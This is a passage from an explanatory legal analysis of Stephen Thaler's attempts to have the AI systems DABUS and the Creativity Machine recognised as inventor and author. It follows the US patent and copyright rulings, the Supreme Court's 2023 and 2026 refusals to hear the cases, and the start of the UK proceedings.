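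Suppose a drug company rents an AI system from its developer, asks it for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and then pays for the trials. Someone who accepts the argument about development costs will want the molecule to be patentable. They can still think the form should say there was no human inventor, without naming a machine instead. They can also think the patent should go to the drug company, which chose the problem and is paying for the trials.

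Abbott would give the patent to the AI's developer, as its owner, unless a contract said otherwise. He relies on accession, the property doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, and argues that this rule does most to encourage inventive AI. But the default matters when a small laboratory negotiates with a large AI company, and in his 2016 article Abbott acknowledges the worry that big businesses would end up with most of the rights. Thaler's cases were never a good test of whether the developer, owner or user should get the patent, because he built, owned and used DABUS himself.

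British copyright law already protects some works that have no human author, without accepting the other two claims. It treats the person who made the arrangements for the work's creation as the author, whether or not that person owns the machine.

In *Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law*, George and Walsh (2022) propose a separate law for machine inventions, which they call AI-IP, and an accompanying international treaty. They want to protect what machines invent without stretching a patent system that assumes inventors are human. Abbott objects that companies would then choose between people and machines based on which brought better legal rights rather than which invented better.

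A separate right would also tempt applicants to disguise their inventions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe how, after the US patent office began giving applications for business methods an extra review in 2000, applicants rewrote them to avoid it. Something similar seems likely here, especially as an office can't easily tell from an invention whether a machine made it.

### Why copyright is different

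Thaler made a similar public-benefit argument for his picture. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025) reports that his petition compared AI with photography, which the Supreme Court ruled eligible for copyright in 1884. Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) supported him again in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) quotes their warning that denying copyright to AI-created works threatens American creativity and economic growth.

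Much of the argument for patents doesn't apply to copyright. A picture is finished when the machine produces it, so there are no trials to pay for. Publishing it reveals everything that copyright protects, and the owner never has to explain how it was made. The remaining argument is the incentive to build and run the machine, which is weak for a single image that costs almost nothing to make. De Rassenfosse and colleagues leave copyright out of their analysis because the incentives differ.

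Copyright also carries less risk of blocking other people than patents do. A company with a million machine-made pictures couldn't use copyright to stop an artist who painted something similar without having seen them, whereas a patent owner can generally stop someone who arrived at the same invention independently. But copyright has no obviousness test that an office could tighten as machines improve. Nelson expects a flood of filings, since AI can generate hundreds or thousands of images in seconds, and thinks this would dilute the value of human creativity.

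Personal expression also matters more in art than in invention. A drug works equally well whoever discovered it, but people often value a picture partly because somebody meant something by it. Nelson thinks copyright exists to protect this human expression.

Thaler's comparison with photography has the same problem. A photographer uses a machine but chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, so the law can protect the photographer's expression. Thaler, however, says that no human authored "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The comparison would help an artist who directs an image generator in detail more than it helps him.

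## Why did US courts refuse to accept DABUS as an inventor?

The federal Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the American courts read that word as meaning a human being. The judges therefore didn't have to settle the wider debate about whether DABUS had invented anything, or whether patents on machine-made inventions would be good for the country, because neither answer could change the definition.

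Thaler lost at every stage. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected his applications in April 2020. A federal district court in Virginia upheld that decision in September 2021, as did the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, in August 2022.

### The patent office

Thaler filed application 16/524,350 for the light and 16/524,532 for the container. The office treated them identically, so the reasoning in its decision on the light also applies to the container.

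US patent law requires each inventor to sign an oath or declaration and allows a substitute statement only in a few situations, such as when the inventor has died, is legally incapacitated or refuses to sign. Thaler filed a substitute statement, claiming that DABUS was "under legal incapacity" because it had no legal personality. In the assignment he signed for DABUS, he also acknowledged payment on the machine's behalf.

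Ten days after he filed, the office notified him that the applications were incomplete because they didn't give the inventor's legal name. Thaler asked it to withdraw the notices. It refused in December 2019 and again, finally, on 22 April 2020. (Some accounts give the date as 27 April, when the office announced the ruling in *Petition decision* (USPTO, 2020).)

The final ruling, *Decision on Petition* (USPTO, 2020), rested on the wording of the Act and on the test for inventorship. The Act refers to inventors as individuals and uses "himself" and "herself". The test is conception, which American courts describe as a "mental act" and as the formation of an idea "in the mind of the inventor". The office concluded that only a human could conceive an invention. It also cited two Federal Circuit cases in which judges had said that inventors must be natural persons, though those cases concerned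 a state and a company.

Thaler argued that by granting him patents on the technology, the office had already accepted the way DABUS invents. The office answered that a patent on a camera doesn't allow the camera to hold a copyright. It also questioned the assignment, since Thaler had acknowledged that DABUS couldn't own property and so presumably had nothing to transfer.

The office said it had not determined "who or what actually created the invention". It was still checking whether the paperwork was complete.

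### The district court

Thaler sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge the decisions of federal agencies. In such cases the court works from the agency's file. The court in Thaler's case, like the British courts, took his account of DABUS as true, so it only had to decide the legal question of whether a machine that invented something alone could be the inventor.

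In *Thaler v. Hirshfeld* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021), Judge Leonie Brinkema held that DABUS could not be an inventor. She thought the court should defer to the patent office's interpretation of the law because the office had considered the question carefully, but added that the interpretation was correct in any case.

Thaler argued that the patent office had to produce evidence that Congress meant to exclude AI. Judge Brinkema thought he had this "exactly backwards". Under Supreme Court precedent, "individual" has its ordinary meaning unless something indicates that Congress intended another, so Thaler had to produce evidence that Congress meant the word to include AI.

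Thaler also suggested that Congress had written the law before AI could invent. Brinkema replied that Congress added the definition of "inventor" in 2011, in the America Invents Act, when AI already existed. This reply is weak, because few members of Congress were probably thinking about machine inventors in 2011. But she didn't need it, because if Congress never considered the question, a court has no reason to think it chose an unusual meaning.

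Brinkema left the policy arguments to Congress, but she cited an October 2020 patent office report in which most of the public commenters thought that current AI could not invent without human intervention. She wrote that AI might one day satisfy accepted meanings of inventorship, but "that time has not yet arrived". That remark is in tension with her assumption that DABUS had made both inventions unaided, though her ruling did not depend on the remark.

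Abbott told Bloomberg, in *Only Humans, Not AI Machines, Get a U.S. Patent, Judge Says* (2021), that the ruling meant these inventions could be protected only outside the United States.

### How the Federal Circuit read "individual"

Judge Leonard Stark wrote the three-judge appeal panel's unanimous opinion, *Thaler v. Vidal* (Stark, 2022). He began by saying that the court did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and any rights of AI systems. The court only had to apply a definition. It interpreted the Act for itself, and Stark did not use Brinkema's point about deference.

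Section 100(f) of the Patent Act defines the inventor as the individual, or the individuals together, "who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention". The Act doesn't define "individual", so Stark relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. The Court held that people couldn't sue an organisation under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against an "individual", because the noun ordinarily means a human being. Congress can give the word a broader meaning, but there has to be some indication that it did.

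Stark found support in the Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes. Under the Act, "person" and "whoever" normally include companies and other associations "as well as individuals". That wording would be odd if "individual" already covered artificial entities.

He then checked whether Congress had meant something broader in the Patent Act, and found signs that it had not. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". An inventor must normally declare that he or she believes himself or herself to be the original inventor. The court didn't decide whether an AI can have beliefs, but Stark noted that nothing in the record showed that one could, and that Thaler himself had made the declaration on DABUS's behalf.

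The pronouns would be weak evidence on their own. Thaler later pointed out that people use gendered pronouns for Siri and Alexa, and that many humans identify with neither "himself" nor "herself". But by this stage the burden was on him, and even if the Act had been neutral, "individual" would have kept its ordinary meaning.

Finally, Stark cited the same two precedents as the patent office, *University of Utah v. Max-Planck* (2013) and *Beech Aircraft v. EDO* (1993). Thaler had argued that they didn't apply to AI. A company can act only through people, so there is normally a human inventor behind anything it invents, whereas an AI does the thinking that a person would otherwise do. Stark answered that the earlier rulings hadn't depended on companies and states being groups of people. Thaler's stronger argument was that nobody in either case had claimed that the institution was the inventor,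 so the judges' remarks weren't necessary to their decisions. But Stark used those cases only to confirm a conclusion he had already drawn from the Act.

### Thaler's replies

Thaler's main textual argument concerned section 101, which says that "whoever invents or discovers" something new and useful may obtain a patent. In *Corrected Opening Brief for Plaintiff-Appellant Stephen Thaler* (Thaler, 2021), he pointed out that section 271 uses the same word for people who infringe patents, and that companies can infringe. He was answering the patent office's 2020 claim that "whoever" suggested a human being. Stark didn't defend that claim, but said that section 101 makes every patent subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor, which uses "individual". He added that a company's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on whether it can invent.

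Thaler next cited section 103, which contains the sentence "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." He argued that refusing a patent because a machine made the invention would violate this rule. Stark replied that section 103 is about obviousness. Congress added the sentence in 1952 to make clear that an invention can result from long, routine experiment and needn't come from a "flash of creative genius."

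Thaler objected that the sentence uses the word "patentability", not "non-obviousness", and accused the court of inventing a "Flash of Human Genius Test". He has a point about the wording, but it is a big stretch to read a general sentence about how people arrive at inventions as an exception to the definition of who can be an inventor. Stark held that the sentence didn't override that definition.

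Thaler also appealed to the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to grant patents to "promote the progress of science and useful arts". He argued that refusing patents on AI inventions would hold back progress and might therefore be unconstitutional. When a law has two plausible readings, courts sometimes avoid the one that raises a serious constitutional doubt. Stark said this rule didn't apply because the Act wasn't ambiguous, and because the clause grants Congress a power that Congress had used by passing the Act. He also said that Thaler had not argued, and could not argue, that restricting inventorship to humans was actually unconstitutional.

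The court addressed the remaining arguments briefly. Stark called the claims about encouraging innovation and disclosure "speculative" and said they had no basis in the text of the Patent Act or in the record. He gave no weight to the South African patent because that country's patent office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

Stark didn't discuss *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), perhaps the most helpful precedent Thaler had. In that case the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically modified organisms, which Congress hadn't foreseen, partly because Congress had used such broad language. Thaler wanted the law read just as broadly to cover inventors Congress hadn't foreseen. But the broad language in *Chakrabarty* describes what people can patent, such as any new "manufacture" or "composition of matter", and nobody in that case disputed that a human had made the invention. The statute's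 word for an inventor, "individual", is much narrower, and *Chakrabarty* gives little support for reading it to include an AI.

### The last two petitions

In September 2022, Thaler asked the three judges, or the full Federal Circuit, to reconsider. *Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (Thaler, 2022) objected to the court's use of dictionaries. Stark had quoted the Oxford English Dictionary's first definition of "individual", a single human being, but a later definition covers a single thing. The dictionary orders its definitions by date, so the first is not necessarily the most common or correct.

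The word "individual" can mean a thing, but in *Mohamad* the Supreme Court looked to its ordinary meaning, and few people would call a chair or a computer program "an individual". Thaler quoted the Court's caution that the word doesn't "invariably" mean a natural person, but the Court also required some sign from Congress before departing from the usual meaning.

Thaler also reported in the petition that the patent office had confirmed at the oral hearing that his two inventions would be unpatentable if he lost. Alternatively, he suggested, the court might consider letting companies be inventors, which would also have required it to abandon its earlier statements. The court refused the petition on 20 October 2022.

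Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear his case on 17 March 2023. According to the docket, *Stephen Thaler, Petitioner v. Katherine K. Vidal* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023), the government waived its right to respond, and the justices, who were due to consider the petition on 21 April, refused it on 24 April. The refusal wasn't a ruling on the merits, but it left the Federal Circuit's interpretation in force nationwide. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Dodges AI Inventor Question with Denial of DABUS Case* (2023) quotes Abbott saying it was "now up to Congress" to decide whether to change the law.

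### What the courts left open

The ruling prevents applicants from naming an AI as an inventor. Stark wrote that the court was not deciding whether "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI" could be patented, so the ruling doesn't bar such patents.

The court in *Thaler v. Vidal* did not decide how much a person has to do to be the inventor of something made with an AI's help. Suppose a chemist asks an AI for molecules that block a certain protein, tests twenty of its suggestions and modifies the best one. The decision leaves open whether the chemist is the inventor, and whether the answer changes if the first suggestion works without modification. The patent office addressed such cases in *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (USPTO, 2024), which it replaced in November 2025.

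The Federal Circuit didn't decide whether a machine can conceive an invention. The patent office had relied on conception, but Judge Stark rested the decision on the word "individual". If Congress changed that word, the courts would have to decide whether conception requires a human mind.

The court also left ownership undecided, because without a valid inventor it had no reason to consider the question. Thaler's brief again relied on accession, adding that if DABUS had been a 3D printer and had printed a container, he would own the container. The comparison doesn't help much, because owning a container doesn't give anyone the right to stop other people from making similar ones.

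### Why Thaler didn't name himself

Under US law, an inventor must be the person who conceived the invention, or one of several people who did. Conception is complete only when the idea is clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could put it into practice "without extensive research or experimentation". Thaler told the patent office that DABUS had done all of this mental work, so he was "prohibited from listing himself", and that a false statement could expose him to criminal penalties.

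He also had civil reasons to worry. People who apply for American patents owe the patent office a duty of candour, or honesty, and a serious breach can make the patent unenforceable. According to the law-journal article *Federal Circuit Decision Casts Doubt on Availability of Patent Protection*, a patent that doesn't name the correct inventor may also be invalid. Even if nobody at the office had questioned naming Thaler as the inventor, a competitor could later have attacked the patents in court by quoting his earlier statements about DABUS.

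Thaler complained that the patent office was in effect telling him to name somebody who hadn't invented anything. The office denied this and agreed that naming such a person would conflict with the law. If DABUS had made the inventions, as Thaler claimed, there was no correct way to complete the form. His brief suggested that the office could let the applications proceed without naming an inventor, but section 115 requires a name.

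In his petition for rehearing, Thaler contrasted US law with Europe, where he expected that an AI's owner could be named as the inventor simply for owning it. He said this approach "cannot work in the United States", where the legal inventor must be whoever conceived the invention.

Thaler applied the conception test a little unevenly. He relied on it to rule himself out as the inventor, but argued that it couldn't rule out DABUS, because no case explains what "formation in the mind" requires and because conception had mattered mainly for settling who invented something first. He can hold both positions only if a machine can conceive.

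Thaler had also partly created the obstacle to naming himself by claiming that he had contributed nothing. If Summerfield is right that somebody had to turn a sentence about a fractal bottle into a workable container, that person would have a strong claim to be the inventor under the conception test. In December 2019, the patent office told Thaler that people who use a machine as a tool can still be inventors if they contribute to the conception, and pointed him to the procedure for correcting a name. To use it honestly, he would have had to say that a person had helped conceive the inventions, which would have ended the test case.

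## Why did US courts refuse copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise"?

Thaler lost his American copyright case because he had told the Copyright Office that a machine made the picture by itself, and the courts read the Copyright Act as protecting only works with a human author. The question was harder than the one in the patent case because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", while the Copyright Act doesn't define "author", and for some works it treats a company as the author.

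The district court relied mostly on history and older cases, and the appeals court on the wording and background of the Copyright Act. Neither court decided whether building and using the machine could make Thaler himself the author, because he raised that argument too late.

### The application

Abbott certified the application on 3 November 2018. It named the Creativity Machine as the author and Thaler as the claimant, and gave "Ownership of the machine" as the reason he held the rights. Abbott also marked the picture as a work made for hire, as if the machine were Thaler's employee. The form listed the machine's domicile as the United States, the year of completion as 2012, and the date of first publication as 25 May 2016.

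The appeal court's opinion dates the application to 19 May 2019, which is wrong. Government lawyers later filed the Copyright Office's certified records in court, with *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (Boyton, Hausken and Munnelly, 2022). The form in those records has the November date, and 19 May 2019 appears on it as the "Registration Decision Date". Thaler's own complaint, reprinted in *Thaler Appendix to Appeal* (2024), also gives November 2018. (The May date is odd in any case, because the Office didn't send its refusal until August.)

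### Three refusals

The refusal letter of 12 August 2019 stated that the picture "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". The examiner relied on two nineteenth-century Supreme Court cases, in which the justices said that copyright protects the products of an author's mind.

An applicant can request reconsideration from the Office twice. In the first request, dated September 2019, Abbott accepted that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but challenged the requirement of a human author. He argued that no statute imposed it and that judges in the "Gilded Age" could not have had AI in mind. He also wrote that the rule encouraged people to lie, since the Office would never have questioned the picture if Thaler had listed himself as the author.

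Abbott asked the Office to acknowledge the AI as the author and give the copyright to Thaler as the AI's owner. He mentioned in passing that Thaler was also the machine's "user and programmer", a phrase Thaler's side later relied on heavily.

The Office refused again on 30 March 2020. Thaler filed a second request that May, and the Office's Review Board rejected it on 14 February 2022. The Board accepted his statement that the machine had worked alone, so, like the patent office, it never investigated whether that was true. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022) explains that the Board also rejected the claim that the picture was a work made for hire, because a machine can't enter into a binding contract.

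### Judge Howell's ruling

Thaler sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, on 2 June 2022. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled against him on 18 August 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (Howell, 2023).

She started with the Act, which protects "original works of authorship". Dictionaries define an author as the source of a creative or intellectual work, so she reasoned that a work needs an originator capable of creative or intellectual labour. That requirement alone doesn't exclude machines if Thaler is right about what his can do. She turned to history to show that the originator must be human.

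The clause of the Constitution that Thaler had cited in the patent case also lets Congress grant copyrights to "authors". Howell concluded from it that copyright was meant to encourage people to create, and that machines need no encouragement. She used the Constitution as evidence of what Congress meant by "author", and did not hold that it forbids copyright in machine-made works.

She also cited the Copyright Act of 1909, under which only a "person" could secure a copyright. Congress meant to keep the same standard of authorship when it replaced that Act in 1976. This is one of her weaker points, because "person" in federal statutes normally includes companies, as the Federal Circuit had noted in the patent case. The word therefore doesn't show that an author has to be human.

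Judge Howell's main precedent was *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that photographs can be copyrighted. The camera only reproduced what was in front of it, but the photographer had posed the subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light, so the justices treated the picture as his own intellectual creation. Howell concluded that copyright can adapt to new tools as long as a human has creative control. The case supports her but doesn't quite settle the matter, because the justices were explaining why a photographer qualified and weren't asked about a picture that no human controlled.

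She found several later cases in which courts had refused to recognise nonhuman authors:

- In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the "monkey selfie" case, an appeal court held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. The court decided only that animals can't sue under the Copyright Act, but it noted that words in the Act such as "widow" and "children" imply humanity.
- In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), another appeal court refused copyright in a garden. Someone had planned the planting, but the garden owed its form to nature.
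- In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a book supposedly contained the words of celestial beings. The court said that copyright requires some human creativity, and found it in the people who had chosen the questions and arranged the answers.

The Urantia case would be quite useful to someone who questions a chatbot and edits its answers into a book, but it helped Thaler less because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture autonomously.

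### The appeal court's reading of the Act

Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which ruled against him on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote the opinion for the three judges, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). They held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to be the author of a work "in the first instance", and based this on seven features of the Act:

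- A copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, and a machine can't own property.
- It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines don't have lives.
- When an author dies, the right to cancel certain earlier transfers of the copyright passes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren. Machines have no heirs.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to provide one.
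- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile. Machines have neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work, and machines "do not intend anything".
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. It defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about a result, for example, and it refers to a machine's owner, maintenance and repair.

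Some of these points are weak individually. Companies have no spouses or natural lifespans, yet they can be authors. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Abbott, 2025), Thaler's side pointed out that the Act has separate rules for works made for hire. Their copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, and nobody can cancel a transfer. The Act therefore works for an author with no lifespan or heirs. The nationality provision seems, if anything, to help Thaler, because it protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality.

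Millett conceded that none of the provisions was a requirement for authorship. Authors don't need children or a conventional signature. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books, even though the law then barred them from owning the copyright. Her last example is hard to reconcile with her first point, that an entity unable to own property "cannot be an author under the statute".

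Her argument is much stronger when you read the provisions together. The Act refers to an author's widow, nationality and death, none of which make sense for a machine. Congress was plainly thinking of human beings when it wrote these rules, and it provided for companies separately, as an exception.

Judge Millett went further than the Federal Circuit had in the patent case, where Judge Stark declined to decide whether an AI could have beliefs. She wrote that machines "lack minds", without citing any evidence. Her ruling would probably have been the same without this statement.

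### What people thought in 1976

The appeal court also looked at how officials understood authorship when Congress passed the Act. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". By 1973 the Office's manual required works to originate from a "human agent". When Congress keeps a term with a settled meaning, courts generally assume that it meant to keep that meaning.

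A commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study copyright and new technology reached a similar view. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. The commission published this in 1978, two years after the Act, so Millett relied on summaries of its earlier meetings, in which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author.

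This evidence shows that nobody in 1976 expected the Act to cover machine authors. It is less clear whether anyone had considered a machine like the one Thaler describes. The commission excluded computers on the grounds that they only follow directions, which he denies is true of the Creativity Machine. But even if Congress never considered such machines, that doesn't help him much, since he needs some sign that "author" includes them.

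Thaler's argument about public benefit also had little success. Millett replied that the Creativity Machine doesn't respond to incentives, and that people who create with AI's help can still get copyright. She acknowledged that people might one day build machines that do respond to incentives, mentioning Data, the android in *Star Trek*, but left that problem to Congress.

### Why the Constitution was left out

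The Copyright Office argued that the Constitution itself requires a human author. The appeals court didn't decide this, because it could resolve the case under the Copyright Act alone.

Congress could amend the Act to protect pictures that machines make alone, but it couldn't use its copyright power to do so if the Constitution's "authors" can only be human. Howell didn't decide that constitutional question either, but anyone challenging such an amendment would probably quote her history of the word "author".

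Howell treated the older cases as direct evidence of what authorship means, whereas Millett cited *Kelley*, *Urantia* and *Naruto* mainly to suggest that Congress had accepted the courts' view by leaving the Act alone. That is weak support, since Congress fails to amend laws for many reasons.

### Work made for hire

If a newspaper's staff write an article as part of their jobs, the law treats the newspaper as the author. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of the picture. He also argued that if companies can be authors, authors don't have to be human.

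Under the Act, a work is made for hire if an employee prepares it as part of "his or her employment", or if it is a specially commissioned work of certain types and both sides sign an agreement to that effect. Howell thought the picture met neither definition, because the pronouns in the first refer to people and a machine can't make the agreement that the second requires. Her more basic objection was that the doctrine decides who owns an existing copyright, and this picture had never had one.

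Under the Act, a company "is considered the author" of work its employees create for it. Millett took "considered" to mean that the author's rights pass instantly from the human creator to the employer. On this reading, a company counts as an author only because a person created the work.

This is probably the most important step in her opinion, because without it companies would be an obvious counterexample to much of her list. She relies heavily on the single word "considered", which suggests that the employer isn't the author in the ordinary sense but doesn't establish who has to be. The definition of a work made for hire supports her better, because it refers to employees and signed agreements, and both normally involve people.

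Thaler tried again in his petition, arguing that a machine could be an employee for copyright purposes only. He cited *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), in which an appeal court held that "employee" can mean one thing in copyright law and another in labour law. But that case was about the human screenwriter of *Friday the 13th*, so it doesn't show that copyright law can treat a machine as a worker.

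Thaler's fallback argument was again accession, the rule that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf. Abbott cited a sixth-century Irish king who is supposed to have applied the rule to a copied book. The government answered that owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of any physical picture it produces, but not of the copyright. The Copyright Act treats the two as separate property, so someone who buys a painting doesn't normally get the right to sell prints of it.

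### The argument Thaler raised too late

In court, Thaler described his own part differently. He told Howell that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" and that he entirely controlled the machine. If so, he might have claimed to be the author himself, as a photographer does.

District judge Beryl Howell wouldn't consider Thaler's argument that he was himself the author. As in the patent case, the court had to work from the agency's file, where Thaler had said that a machine created the picture autonomously. On appeal, he needed to explain in his opening brief why Howell was wrong to exclude the argument, but he wrote only one sentence, saying that she had misunderstood the record. Judge Patricia Millett held that a bare assertion wasn't enough, so Thaler had waived the argument, or lost the right to have the court decide it.

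Thaler's side complained about this in its last filing, *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Abbott, 2026). It insisted that he had disclaimed only "traditional" human authorship, and that the words "without any creative contribution from a human actor" came from the Copyright Office. This is right about the wording, and the 2019 request did call Thaler the machine's user and programmer. But Abbott mentioned those facts when discussing who should own the copyright, and the same letter asked the Office to recognise the AI as the author. An official reading it is unlikely to have guessed that Thaler was also claiming to be the author.

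Thaler also had a tactical reason to keep his own role small. The petition recommended the case to the Supreme Court partly because he had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution", so that the justices would have no disputed facts to sort out. The more he did to make the picture, the less it tested whether a machine can be an author. (Accounts of whether he prompted the machine conflict in any case.)

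The waiver makes the appeal court's ruling narrow, because it covers only a picture whose sole listed author is a machine. Millett wrote that a work can have copyright if its author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Thaler had done all three, but she didn't say that doing those things is enough to make someone an author, and the waiver meant she didn't have to decide.

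Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) welcomed the decision but expected its practical effect to be "thin", because an applicant can name the person who used the AI. Naming a person may not satisfy the Copyright Office, however. It had already refused to register the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose author had typed hundreds of prompts or more. Millett mentioned the dispute over such refusals but said it had no bearing on this case.

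### The petition to the Supreme Court

The appeal court refused to reconsider the case on 12 May 2025, and no judge on the full court asked for a vote on rehearing it. Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 9 October, asking whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person".

Thaler pointed out in his petition that Congress had listed things copyright doesn't cover, such as ideas and procedures, and had not included works by nonhumans. But that list limits what copyright protects within a work, not who can be an author.

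A better argument rested on a 1951 case, in which a judge wrote that an artist copying a painting might produce a variation by mistake, perhaps because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder, and could then "adopt it as his and copyright it". Someone who runs an AI system and picks out a striking image might argue much the same. But this would make Thaler the author, and he had already lost the right to argue that he was.

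The government at first declined to respond, but on 26 November the Court asked it to, which usually means at least one justice wants to hear from the other side before voting. Its response, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), repeated most of the appeal court's reasoning and argued that Thaler had exaggerated what was at stake. No appeal court had accepted a nonhuman author, so there was no disagreement for the justices to resolve. None of Thaler's photography cases involved an applicant who named the camera as the author. The Copyright Office had also registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025.

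Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called the government's brief restrained because it relied on the Copyright Act and avoided the wider debate about innovation. That approach was sensible, since making the question look narrow gave the Court less reason to take the case.

In February 2026 the reply cited two more definitions from the Act. One defines an "anonymous work" as a work on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author". Patently-O's *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight* (2026) described this as a central puzzle in the brief, because it is odd to mention natural persons if every author is one. But a work can have a human author whom nobody has identified. The Act also changes an anonymous work's copyright term to the usual life plus 70 years if the author's identity is revealed, so Congress seems to have expected the author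 to be a person.

The other definition, of a "United States work", refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. This is harder to reconcile with Millett's claim that Congress avoided using "author" by itself for nonhuman entities. But the phrase applies to films and other audiovisual works, which companies usually make through employees. It probably reflects the rule on works made for hire, and a machine isn't a legal entity anyway.

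Thaler had also asked the Court to hold his petition until it decided two cases about the President's power to dismiss officials, one of which involved Perlmutter. Sauer and colleagues replied that the Review Board had refused Thaler's application years before either dispute began.

### What the refusal of 2 March 2026 means

The justices considered the petition on 27 February 2026 and refused it on 2 March. The docket, which SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* reproduces, gives no reasons and records only "Petition DENIED". (A law professor, Lea Bishop, submitted a brief supporting neither side six days later.)

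The Supreme Court refused certiorari, which means it declined to hear the case, so reports that it "ruled" against copyright for AI art are wrong. The Court chooses which cases to hear, and a refusal doesn't endorse the appeal court's reasoning or create a precedent. The justices may have agreed with the appeal court's decision, thought the question too narrow, or preferred to wait until appeal courts disagreed.

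Some more careful accounts also slightly overstate the effect of the denial. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026) correctly reports that the Court declined to consider the question, but adds that the denial "does reinforce a foundational principle" of copyright law. The denial did not strengthen that principle.

For Thaler, the practical result was the same as a defeat, since the Copyright Office's refusal is now final. The appeal court's ruling remains binding on the federal district court in Washington. Unlike the Federal Circuit's patent decision, it doesn't bind courts in the rest of the country, but the Copyright Office applies the human-authorship rule to all applications. An appeal court in New York or California could disagree, which would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to consider the issue.

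That disagreement is more likely to come from someone who claims to be the author than from another applicant who names a machine. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, for example, an artist is seeking copyright in a prize-winning picture that he made by giving an image generator at least 624 prompts.

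## Why did the UK courts refuse both the machine as inventor and Thaler as owner?

In Britain, Thaler argued that a machine can be an inventor, the same argument he lost in the American patent case. He also argued that owning the machine gave him the right to patent what it invented. The British courts ruled on the ownership question, which the US courts never reached, and Thaler lost on both points at every stage between December 2019 and December 2023.

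One appeal judge would have let the applications go ahead. He agreed that DABUS wasn't an inventor, but thought Thaler had filled in the form honestly and that the law required nothing more.

### Sections 7 and 13

Section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 deals with who can have a patent. Anyone may apply, but the patent office may grant a patent only to:

- the inventor;
- someone who owned the rights in the invention from the start because of a law or a contract, as employers often do;
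- someone who later acquired the rights from either of these, for example by buying them.

Section 7's list of who may be granted a patent ends with the words "and to no other person". The section also defines the inventor as the "actual deviser of the invention" and treats the applicant as entitled to the patent unless someone shows otherwise.

Section 13 is mostly procedural. It gives inventors the right to be named on the patent. It also required Thaler to identify on his forms the person he believed to be the inventor and to explain where his own right to the patent came from.

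Thaler said he wasn't the inventor, and he couldn't have bought the rights from DABUS because a machine can't make a contract. (He had called himself DABUS's "assignee" in July 2019 but later dropped the claim.) That left only the second category.

### From the patent office to the Supreme Court

Huw Jones, a deputy director of the UK Intellectual Property Office, ruled against Thaler on 4 December 2019, after a hearing in November. Jones took Thaler's word that DABUS had created the inventions, but held that DABUS wasn't a "person" and that owning it gave Thaler no right to apply for patents (UK Intellectual Property Office, 2019). He also doubted that patents were needed to get machine inventions published, since an owner could put them on the internet. He wanted a wider debate about changing the law, rather than have machine inventions "shoehorned arbitrarily into existing legislation".

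Thaler appealed to the High Court, complaining among other things that the office had prejudged his case. Shortly before the hearing, the office had updated its manual to tell examiners that an "AI Inventor" was not acceptable. According to NIPC Law, Mr Justice Marcus Smith thought this complaint "should never have been taken", because Jones had applied the law and not the manual. The judge dismissed the appeal on 21 September 2020 and described Thaler's claim to the patents as hopeless.

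The High Court's order (2020) required Thaler to pay the office's legal costs, a sum the two sides had agreed confidentially. The court also refused him permission to appeal because it considered his questions interesting only as policy. IPWatchdog's *UK Judge Upholds Refusal of DABUS Patents* (2020) quotes Abbott saying that if current laws don't protect AI-generated inventions, "it is time these laws were reviewed".

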